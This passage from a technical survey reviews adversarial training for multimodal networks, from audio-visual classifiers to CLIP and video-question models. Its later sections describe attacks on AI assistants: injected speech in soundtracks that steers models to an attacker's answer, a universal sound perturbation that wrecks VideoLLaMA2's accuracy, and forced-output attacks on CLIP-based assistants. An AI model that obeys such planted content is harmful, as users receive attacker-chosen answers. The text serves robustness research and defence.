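If the gradients in four frames are 1, 1, 1 and 1, separate perturbations for each frame and a single shared perturbation both raise the loss by $4\epsilon$. If the gradients are 1, 1, 1 and −1, separate perturbations still raise it by $4\epsilon$, but a shared one raises it by only $2\epsilon$. Fast movement or a cut within a segment therefore weakens the training attack, which uses a shared perturbation. A real attacker can still choose a different perturbation for every frame, so the network trains on only some of the attacks it may face.

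Two extra terms in the attack partly make up for this. The attack maximises

$$L-\lambda_1 V-\lambda_2 S,$$

where $L$ is the classification loss, $V$ measures how much the features of each source vary over time, and $S$ is the cosine similarity between the sound and picture features. Lowering $V$ steers the attack towards features that stay the same throughout the clip, so a perturbation computed on a few frames is more likely to work on the others. Lowering $S$ makes the sound and picture disagree. Zhang and colleagues designed both terms to help perturbations transfer from one network to another.

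### Raising the difficulty in cycles

Networks can overfit to the particular attack used in their training. Zhang and colleagues try to prevent this with a curriculum, a schedule that moves from easy examples to harder ones. At the start of each cycle, the attack is weak because it uses few frames and few steps. Both numbers then rise, along with the share of fusion-layer neurons that the trainer switches off at random, so the network has to classify stronger attacks with less of its fusion layer.

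The parts of the curriculum were tested on one network, which adds together the features from a ResNet picture branch and a VGG sound branch. With the shares of frames sampled and neurons switched off both fixed at 20%, the network withstood 3.8 percentage points more attacks than with standard adversarial training. Raising both shares from 5% to 20% added another 0.8 points when the increase was linear and 1.4 when it followed a cosine curve. Most of the improvement therefore came from sampling frames and switching off neurons, not from changing the difficulty. Fixing both shares at 5% gave worse results, as did switching off 40% of the neurons without sampling frames.

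Some of these differences may be due to chance. Tian and Xu's version of Kinetics-Sounds has 15,516 clips. If Zhang and colleagues used the same clips, their test set, a tenth of the total, has about 1,550 clips, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Comparing two networks on the same clips is somewhat more precise, but a gain of 0.8 points in one network is still weak evidence.

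Zhang and colleagues also tested different sampling ratios. Sampling more frames made the network more robust but took more time, and beyond a certain ratio the improvement was small. The main open question about the method is how much robustness the network loses when frames share a perturbation, which they did not test separately.

### Results under joint attacks

For the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained eight networks with different branches and two types of fusion, and attacked each one using full knowledge of its parameters. The attack altered sound and picture together and included both extra terms. Methods with adversarial training withstood it 10.9 percentage points more often than Tian and Xu's defence and mix-up. The new method did best, an average of 2.28 points ahead of CRMT with adversarial training, and its lead on MIT-MUSIC was 2.2 points.

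This reverses Li and colleagues' ranking, in which mix-up beat adversarial training. The stronger test attack is a likely reason. Mix-up smooths the network's decision boundaries but never trains it on the worst perturbation, so its advantage may shrink as attacks get better at finding it. The datasets and networks also differ, and Li and colleagues may have tuned their adversarial training less carefully than their own method.

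The small lead over CRMT is less convincing. Zhang and colleagues trained their networks on the same kind of attack they used in the test, while the standard adversarial training baseline used ten-step PGD, so part of the gain could come from this match. Training a baseline with the two extra terms but without shared perturbations or a curriculum would separate the causes, as would testing all the networks with an attack that wasn't used to train any of them.

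Zhang and colleagues do not report the defended networks' clean accuracy or how much training time the method saves compared with standard adversarial training, so it is unclear how much the method improves the trade-off between robustness, clean accuracy and computation. Clean accuracy is especially important because a network can become more robust by ignoring a source, as the action-recognition networks did.

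In principle, a network's accuracy under joint attack gives only a lower limit on its accuracy when one source is attacked. A network that scores 40% under joint attack could score 40% when only the picture is attacked and 75% when only the sound is, or the other way round. The joint scores therefore do not show whether joint training protected both sources or mostly one.

### Deepfake detection and speech recognition

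Published results on adversarial training for audio-visual speech recognition and deepfake detection seem scarce. Recent robustness tests of deepfake detectors often use ordinary corruption rather than adversarial attacks. *Ariadne's Thread of LipSync* (2026) introduces a detector for videos with lips altered to match different speech, and tests it with 12 kinds of altered sound, such as noise, echo and changed pitch.

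The detector's accuracy was 97.1% when the pitch was lower, 79.6% when it was higher and 70.4% with light noise. It still gave the fake the higher score in at least 97% of pairs of one real and one fake video. The noise had mostly shifted the scores of real and fake videos together, so the usual cut-off was in the wrong place. Adjusting the cut-off could fix this for a known type of noise, but an attacker would also try to change the order of the scores.

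### Models that also take in text

Large models that answer questions about videos take in sound, pictures and text. In a small test, Zhang and colleagues created 100 joint attacks on their conventional networks and used them on VideoLLaMA2, one such model. When asked which object was making the sound, it answered incorrectly for 74 of the attacks.

Attacking only the sound can be enough to make a network that combines sound and video fail. In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) computed a single sound perturbation to add to every clip in a dataset. It lowered VideoLLaMA2's accuracy on questions about everyday videos from 95.6% to 3.9%. The perturbation was loud, with about four times the energy of the original sound by their measure. A quieter one, with about one and a half times the original sound's energy, still lowered accuracy to 11%. Both attacks left the picture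 intact, but the model did not use it to make up for the altered sound.

Hussain and colleagues named adversarial training as a possible defence but did not test it. Each of their perturbations took 150 passes through the attacker's training data to compute, so a trainer could not compute a new one for every batch. It would be more practical to keep one perturbation and update it alongside the model, as Tu and colleagues did with their object, but the model might then learn to filter out that one sound. Perturbations computed on VideoLLaMA2 rarely worked on two other models, so training against one perturbation might not protect against another.

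In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) trained a model on attacked videos, but the attack was ordinary speech. They added a computer voice to the soundtrack, and the voice named a wrong answer to the question. On WorldSense, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos, Gemini 3.7 Flash chose that answer in 43.4% of cases with the voice, up from 9.5% without it. PandaGPT, an older model, was almost unaffected. Chen and Ghadiyaram attribute this to its poor understanding of speech, which makes it another model that resists an attack by ignoring the attacked source.

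They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model, with low-rank adaptation. They added misleading speech to videos from AudioSet and trained the model to give the original sound label. The table compares this with fine-tuning on clean videos and with an instruction to ignore commands embedded in the video. All figures are percentages on WorldSense.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attacker's answer chosen |
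|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 24.1 | 60.6 |
| Instruction | 49.3 | 25.0 | 58.8 |
| Fine-tuning on clean videos | 49.8 | 25.4 | 58.3 |
| Fine-tuning on attacked videos | 48.6 | 28.1 | 52.0 |

Training on attacked videos barely reduced accuracy on clean videos, but it recovered only four of the nearly 25 points lost to the attack, and fine-tuning on clean videos recovered more than one point. The gain may have been small partly because the model learned to name sounds despite misleading speech and then had to answer quite different questions. Examples closer to the test questions might have helped more. The method is also weaker than strict adversarial training because the added speech was not computed against the model's current parameters.

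Ignoring speech would be a poor solution, since many questions about videos depend on what people say. The model has to work out which speech belongs to the scene, and an attacker can also support the false answer in the picture. When asked what was visible in another set of videos, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave the attacker's answer in 24% of cases when only the added voice named it, 50% when only on-screen text did and 83% when both did. Chen and Ghadiyaram tested the fine-tuned model only against the added voice, so it is unknown whether its training on misleading speech also helps against misleading on-screen text.

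## Vision-language models and perturbed embeddings

Vision-language models combine images and text to answer questions about photographs, search image collections and write captions. FGSM and PGD attack a photograph by shifting its pixels slightly, but they do not work directly on text because a word cannot be shifted slightly. Many researchers therefore train networks on perturbed embeddings, the vectors that represent words or image regions inside a network. This training has mostly improved accuracy on clean data, and there is little evidence that it protects networks against attacks on real text. Other researchers have trained CLIP, which matches images with descriptions, against real attacks on the image, the text or both. In their experiments, training against attacks on one input gave almost no protection against attacks on the other.

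### From words to vectors

A language model splits a sentence into tokens (words or parts of words) and looks up each token's vector in a table. The sentence becomes a matrix $X$ with one vector per token. The loss has a gradient with respect to $X$, but a small step along that gradient almost always leads to vectors that don't match any token.

An attack on real text has to search through token replacements instead. A 20-token sentence and a vocabulary of 30,000 allow about 600,000 single-token swaps, and testing each one takes a forward pass. Many swaps also change the correct answer. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann et al., 2025) cites a word-level attack whose developers found that 56.5% of its changes altered the meaning of the sentence. Training on sentences with altered meanings but their original labels would teach the network mistakes.

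Perturbing the embeddings avoids the search. The attacker's problem becomes

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_F\le\epsilon} L\big(f(X+\delta;\theta),\,y\big),$$

where $\|\delta\|_F$ is the overall size of the perturbation. PGD solves it approximately, as it does for images, except that each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, instead of its sign.

### What a perturbed embedding means in real text

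Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, call an attacker who perturbs embeddings strictly stronger than one who edits text, because perturbations can change embeddings in ways that no edit could. This holds only if the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is large enough to include the edits. Replacing word $a$ with word $b$ moves one vector from $v_a$ to $v_b$, so the swap is within the budget only if $\|v_b-v_a\|\le\epsilon$.

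Budgets in practice can be far smaller. In one of their tests, Zhu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 1% of the size of $X$. For a sentence of 25 tokens whose vectors all have length 1, $X$ has size 5 and the budget is 0.05. Two unrelated words with vectors at right angles are 1.41 apart. Even two similar words, with a cosine of 0.8, are 0.63 apart, more than twelve times the budget. This model also excludes inserting or deleting a word, because that changes the length of the sentence and the position of every later word.

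A small embedding perturbation usually corresponds to no sentence. It shifts every word's embedding slightly, whereas a real attacker changes one or two words, which moves their embeddings much further. Training on such perturbations may still help against word swaps if it makes the network smoother over longer distances, but only a test with real edits could show this. Zhang and colleagues took their perturbation budgets for VARMAT from this line of work. Their networks' robustness to perturbed features also carried over unevenly to raw inputs.

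### FreeLB and the accuracy of language models

In 2017, Miyato and colleagues perturbed word embeddings to improve text classifiers that had few labelled examples. Zhu and colleagues later applied the idea to large pretrained language models. They say they are interested in accuracy on new data rather than security.

Their method, FreeLB, starts from a random perturbation and takes $K$ steps of PGD. As in free adversarial training, each backward pass serves both the perturbation and the parameters. Free training updates the parameters after every pass, so each perturbation is slightly out of date by the time the network learns from it. FreeLB keeps the parameters fixed during the attack and then makes one update with the average gradient:

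$$\frac1K\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\nabla_\theta L\big(f(X+\delta_t;\theta),\,y\big).$$

The network thus learns from weak and strong versions of the same attack, as if the batch were $K$ times larger.

On GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, FreeLB raised the language model BERT's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4 and the stronger RoBERTa's from 88.5 to 88.8. On the development data, RoBERTa gained about 3.6 points on a grammar task with 8,500 training examples and 0.4 points on an inference task with 393,000. This suggests that FreeLB mainly reduces overfitting, which is worse when training data is scarce.

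Zhu and colleagues measured robustness to perturbed embeddings but not to attacks with real text. On the grammar task, the largest increase in loss that PGD found near a correctly classified sentence had a median of 0.00061 after ordinary training and 0.00014 after FreeLB. After standard PGD training the median was 0.0128, about twenty times worse than after ordinary training.

FreeLB is still in use. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a logical reasoning competition, added it to a multilingual language model. The model scored 57.53 with either FreeLB or a penalty on inconsistent outputs. Because the penalty took less computation, the team dropped FreeLB when it moved to a larger model.

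### VILLA's loss terms

*Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) extended FreeLB to images and text. The paper applied its method, VILLA, mainly to UNITER, one of the best vision-language networks of the time. In UNITER, a fixed object detector first turns the image into a set of region features $z_i$. A transformer then processes these and the word embeddings $z_t$ together, starting at its first layer.

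VILLA minimises the sum of three terms, $L_{\text{clean}}+R_{\text{at}}+\alpha R_{\text{kl}}$. The first is the usual loss on clean data. The second is the loss under attack:

$$R_{\text{at}}=\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}L\big(f(z_i+\delta_i,\;z_t),\,y\big)+\max_{\|\delta_t\|\le\epsilon}L\big(f(z_i,\;z_t+\delta_t),\,y\big).$$

VILLA perturbs the image features and the text embeddings separately, pairing each with the clean version of the other source. It is therefore an example of summed training with a clean term, applied to embeddings. Perturbing both sources at once gave similar performance.

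The third term, $R_{\text{kl}}$, has the same structure but compares the perturbed output with the clean output instead of the right answer. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, computed in both directions, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 90% on the clean input and 55% on the perturbed one, the answer is still right, but $R_{\text{kl}}$ penalises the loss of confidence.

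Gan and colleagues use three attack steps and say this takes three times the computation of ordinary training. Their published algorithm seems to need more, because each step evaluates the clean input, the perturbed image and the perturbed text. By the pass counts used earlier, that would be up to nine forward and backward passes per update instead of one. To limit the extra computation, they trained the smaller UNITER model normally for 100,000 steps and adversarially for another 100,000. For the larger UNITER model, only the last 75,000 of 500,000 steps were adversarial. They then fine-tuned both models adversarially on each task.

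### What VILLA improved

The table gives scores on clean test data. In VQA, the network answers questions about images, and in VCR it also gives the reason for its answer. In NLVR², it predicts whether a sentence is true of two images, and in SNLI-VE, whether an image supports a sentence. The last row is the percentage of captions for which the network ranks the right photograph first.

| Task | UNITER, base | With VILLA | UNITER, large | With VILLA |
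|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA | 72.9 | 73.7 | 74.0 | 74.9 |
| VCR | 58.2 | 60.6 | 62.8 | 65.7 |
| NLVR² | 77.9 | 79.3 | 80.0 | 81.5 |
| SNLI-VE | 78.3 | 79.0 | 79.4 | 80.0 |
| Flickr30k, image retrieval | 72.5 | 74.7 | 75.6 | 76.3 |

Adversarial pretraining alone raised the base model's average over six tasks by 0.5 points, adversarial fine-tuning alone by 0.8, and both together by 1.15. For the large model, the corresponding gains on VQA and VCR averaged 0.5, 1.2 and 1.9 points. (The paper gives larger gains because it lists UNITER's average as 72.32, when its four scores average 73.32.) Gan and colleagues tried adversarial pretraining from the first step, which doubled the number of adversarial steps for the base model and added only 0.1 points on VQA after adversarial fine-tuning.

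The choice of perturbed source made little difference:

| Perturbed source | VQA, base | VCR, base | VQA, large | VCR, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.70 | 57.31 | 73.82 | 62.15 |
| Text | 73.50 | 59.67 | 74.55 | 64.63 |
| Image | 73.50 | 59.68 | 74.46 | 64.51 |
| Each in turn | 73.59 | 59.75 | 74.69 | 65.18 |

Perturbing only one source gave at least about three quarters of the full gain in every case. Noise in either source seems to be enough if the purpose is to reduce overfitting. The consistency term mattered more on VQA, where fine-tuning the base model with FreeLB alone reached 72.82 and fine-tuning it with VILLA reached 73.29.

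### Why these gains are not evidence of robustness

The two VILLA tables report scores only on clean data. Gan and colleagues aimed to improve clean accuracy and left adversarial attacks to future work. The closest they came to a robustness test was a set of reworded questions. VILLA raised the score on the original questions from 70.35 to 71.27 and on the reworded ones from 64.56 to 65.35. Rewording lowered the score by 5.9 points with VILLA and 5.8 without it, so VILLA made the network more accurate but no less sensitive to wording.

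Perturbing the region features also differs from attacking the image. VILLA leaves the object detector unchanged, and that detector is an ordinary network. A small change to the pixels may change its features by far more than $\epsilon$, or make it select different regions. Defences with frozen branches have the same problem.

Adversarial training on pixels usually lowers clean accuracy, whereas perturbing embeddings improved it. One likely reason is that a small embedding perturbation destroys little useful information. A slightly shifted vector for "dog" is still much closer to "dog" than to any other word. Gan and colleagues also observed less overfitting in a second network, LXMERT, whose accuracy fell on training data and rose on validation data.

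### Fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder

Researchers working on CLIP have aimed for robustness from the start. CLIP's image encoder $g$ and text encoder $h$ produce vectors of the same length, and the model scores a pair by how closely the two vectors align. To classify a photograph, a user encodes a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" for every class and picks the class whose sentence scores highest. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on those classes.

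Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA, which fine-tunes the image encoder on attacked images with known classes. The text encoder stays fixed. If $S_j$ is the sentence for class $j$ and $y$ is the right class, the loss for one image is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{\,h(S_y)\cdot g(x+\delta)}}{\sum_j e^{\,h(S_j)\cdot g(x+\delta)}}.$$

This is ordinary adversarial training of a classifier, with sentence vectors in place of the last layer. It requires only that the vector for an image of a dog stay closer to the vector for the "dog" sentence than to those for the other sentences. The encoder may therefore discard details that other tasks need, such as the dog's colour or the writing on a sign behind it.

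FARE, the method of Schlarmann and colleagues in *Robust CLIP* (2024), uses no labels. It makes a copy $g_0$ of the original encoder and trains the new one to reproduce the copy's clean output even when the image is under attack:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\big\|g(x+\delta)-g_0(x)\big\|_2^2.$$

A low loss helps preserve the ranking of any two descriptions when an image is attacked. Suppose the original encoder's vector for the clean image scores description $a$ higher than description $b$ by a margin $M$, and the trained encoder's vector for the attacked image is within a distance $r$ of that vector. If scores are dot products, the margin can shrink by at most $r\,\|h(a)-h(b)\|$, so $a$ still scores higher if this is less than $M$. This holds even if neither description was in the training data. Larger systems built around CLIP can use the trained encoder without being retrained.

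Results on clean images fit this reasoning. TeCoA did better than FARE on ImageNet, the dataset whose labels it was trained on. On other datasets, it lost much more accuracy than FARE's design would suggest is necessary. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares the methods after fine-tuning on image–caption pairs. FARE beat TeCoA in ten of eleven scores on clean images, once by 23 points. The paper's own method, TRAG, beat FARE in ten of the eleven.

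For a large CLIP model on ImageNet, Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that FARE lowered clean accuracy only from 76.4% to 74.7%. It raised accuracy under two of the attacks in AutoAttack from 0.0% to 47.6%, at a budget of 2/255. FARE and TeCoA also protected assistants built on CLIP. Assistants with the original encoder were highly vulnerable to attacks meant to force a chosen output, but those with TeCoA or FARE encoders trained at the larger of two budgets resisted every attempt.

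FARE is not always the most robust method under attack. The training of *TGA-ZSR* also uses the attention that a caption directs to parts of the image. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that TGA-ZSR's robust accuracy is 23.8 points higher than FARE's and its clean accuracy 3.4 points lower. In the same results, FARE was only about 13 points better than undefended CLIP, a much smaller gain than on ImageNet above. The rankings of these methods evidently depend heavily on the datasets and the training set-up.

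### Robust images do not make robust text

Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied FARE's idea to the text encoder. Their method, LEAF, trains the encoder to give an altered sentence nearly the same vector that the original sentence had before training. The attacker may change one character. To choose the change, the training attack tries a space at each of 50 random positions, keeps the position with the highest loss, and then tries 50 random characters there. Attacking 128 sentences this way took 3.2 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for a more thorough search. In a short comparison, the two searches gave almost the same robustness, 59.8% for LEAF's and 60.2% for the thorough one.

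A one-character edit can change a sentence's meaning, as when "cat" becomes "car". Training the encoder to treat the two versions alike would damage its representation of both words. LEAF therefore rejects edits that create a new English word. Without this rule, clean accuracy on ImageNet fell to 65.5%, about nine points below that of the model with only a robust image encoder.

Combining ordinary and robust encoders directly tests cross-source transfer. The table shows results for the same large CLIP model. AG-News is a set of news texts to sort by topic, and the attack on it changes one character.

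| Robust encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | AG-News, clean | AG-News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4 | 0.0 | 74.4 | 44.7 |
| Image | 74.7 | 47.6 | 78.7 | 44.5 |
| Text | 73.4 | 0.0 | 73.9 | 60.1 |
| Both | 72.6 | 46.0 | 78.0 | 63.2 |

Training the image encoder left accuracy under text attacks almost unchanged, and training the text encoder did not improve accuracy under image attacks. Results were similar for two larger models, although in one of them training the image encoder lowered accuracy under text attacks by 2.9 points. Adding a robust text encoder to a robust image encoder slightly reduced robustness to image attacks, by 0.5 to 2.1 points across the three models.

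This is much milder than the negative transfer in the camera–lidar and action-recognition networks. The reason may be CLIP's structure. Its encoders share no parameters, and the score multiplies their outputs together, so the network cannot shift weight from one source to the other. If the image encoder gave every photograph the same vector, CLIP could not tell the photographs apart, however good its text encoder was. Training therefore cannot make CLIP ignore the attacked source and has to make each encoder robust.

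Changing one random character per sentence during training raised accuracy under attack on AG-News by a surprising 9.9 points, more than half the 18.7-point gain from the full training attack. Random noise is a poor substitute for adversarial perturbations in images. In text, however, there are far fewer ways to change one character than there are to change every pixel in an image, so random edits cover a much larger part of what an attacker can do.

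### Attacking the image and the text in training

Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the two encoders separately and did not test attacks on both at once. In *Multimodal Adversarial Defense for Vision-Language Models by Leveraging One-To-Many Relationships*, Waseda, Tejero-de-Pablos and Echizen (2024) trained CLIP on such attacks for retrieval, which means finding the right caption for a photograph or the reverse. They present this as the first defence of its kind, though Zhou and colleagues had posted a similar one the month before.

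One training update has three steps:

1. BERT-Attack, a program that replaces important words with plausible alternatives, changes one token of the caption to make it match the photograph less well.
2. Two steps of PGD change the photograph so that it matches the altered caption less well, with a budget of 2/255.
3. The trainer updates both encoders so that each altered photograph matches its own altered caption better than the other captions in the batch, and vice versa.

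This is joint training that attacks the sources one after the other, because no single method can change words and pixels together. Reversing the order made little difference. Using CLIP's full training loss to choose the words would have taken 461 seconds per update instead of 8.8, because that loss compares every caption with every photograph.

The table gives results on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs. In each pair, the first number is the percentage of photographs for which the right caption ranked first, and the second is the percentage of captions for which the right photograph ranked first. The tests used the same budgets as training.

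| Training | Clean | Text attacked | Image attacked | Both attacked | Time per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1 / 77.2 | 75.4 / 53.1 | 11.9 / 10.1 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 1.1 s |
| FARE | 75.9 / 61.0 | 53.2 / 40.2 | 69.7 / 55.1 | 27.1 / 21.0 | 7.8 s |
| TeCoA, adapted | 83.1 / 68.2 | 64.7 / 42.7 | 77.7 / 61.9 | 27.5 / 17.6 | 10.3 s |
| Joint | 83.7 / 67.5 | 72.2 / 51.1 | 77.4 / 61.4 | 37.5 / 24.8 | 8.8 s |

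The adapted TeCoA updates all parameters but attacks only images during training, so it shows how image-only adversarial training affects robustness to text attacks. Its scores under text attack were more than ten points below those of ordinary training, mostly because its clean accuracy was lower. The ordinary network kept 82% and 69% of its two clean scores under the text attack, and the adapted TeCoA kept 78% and 63%, so image-only training made the network only slightly more sensitive to altered text. Zhou and colleagues also found a drop, of two to five points, as mentioned earlier.

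Joint training kept 86% and 76%. It was as good as the adapted TeCoA against image attacks and lost no more clean accuracy. Each update took less time because it used two PGD steps instead of ten. For retrieval, there seems little reason to attack only the image during training. Waseda and colleagues did not train on text attacks alone or compare joint training with alternating or worst-source training.

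### One attacked source or two

Waseda and colleagues chose their method for its performance when both sources are attacked. Some of the versions they rejected look better against an attacker who can alter only one source. In one, PGD pushes the photograph's vector away from its clean vector instead of away from the caption's. In another, simple automatic word edits replace BERT-Attack.

| Version of joint training | Clean | Text attacked | Image attacked | Both attacked | Time per update |
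|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 83.7 / 67.5 | 72.2 / 51.1 | 77.4 / 61.4 | 37.5 / 24.8 | 8.8 s |
| Different goal for PGD | 90.6 / 76.5 | 80.4 / 59.4 | 70.7 / 57.0 | 16.2 / 11.6 | 8.5 s |
| Simple word edits | 86.2 / 71.5 | 72.3 / 48.6 | 82.5 / 67.4 | 35.5 / 22.5 | 3.6 s |

With the different goal for PGD, the network scored less than two points lower on clean data than with ordinary training. The lower of its scores under single-source attacks was 70.7 for finding captions and 57.0 for finding photographs, compared with 72.2 and 51.1 for the chosen version. Someone who expects attacks on only one source might well prefer it, but under attacks on both it scored less than half as high as the chosen version. Training with simple word edits lowered the score under joint attack by only about two points and took 41% of the time, which again suggests that defending against small changes to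 text does not require an elaborate training attack.

In tests, a joint attack can be weaker than an attack on one source alone. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* reports a retrieval score of 24.0% for a TeCoA network when BERT-Attack altered only the text. The score was 10.5% when separate attacks altered the text and the image, but 27.8% under Co-Attack, which coordinates the two. An attacker with access to both sources can always leave the image alone, so Co-Attack evidently missed stronger perturbations. Zhou and colleagues report that their jointly trained network beat TeCoA under Co-Attack, but a stronger attack might give a different margin.

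### More captions for each photograph

A photograph has many correct descriptions, and Waseda and colleagues suspected that training on only one of them limits robustness. Flickr30k has five captions for each photograph. Adding the other four to joint training raised the scores under joint attack from 36.4% to 45.6% for finding captions and from 24.9% to 32.2% for finding photographs. Clean scores also rose, by 1.1 and 4.2 points. Captions from an image-to-text model helped less, raising the scores under attack to 40.3% and 27.8%.

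Extra images were harder to use. Adding two AI-generated variations of each photograph helped, but adding more than two could reduce robustness, apparently because the generated images differed too much from real photographs. Generated images had raised both the clean and robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 classifiers, as extra captions do here.

The advantage of joint training depends on the task having two inputs. Waseda and colleagues trained BLIP, another vision-language network, to write captions, a task whose only input is the photograph. Under attack, the undefended network scored 35.5 on a scale that measures agreement with human captions. Joint training raised the score to 74.4, but FARE, which trains against image attacks alone, raised it to 77.8. Joint training with the additional human captions reached 83.6.
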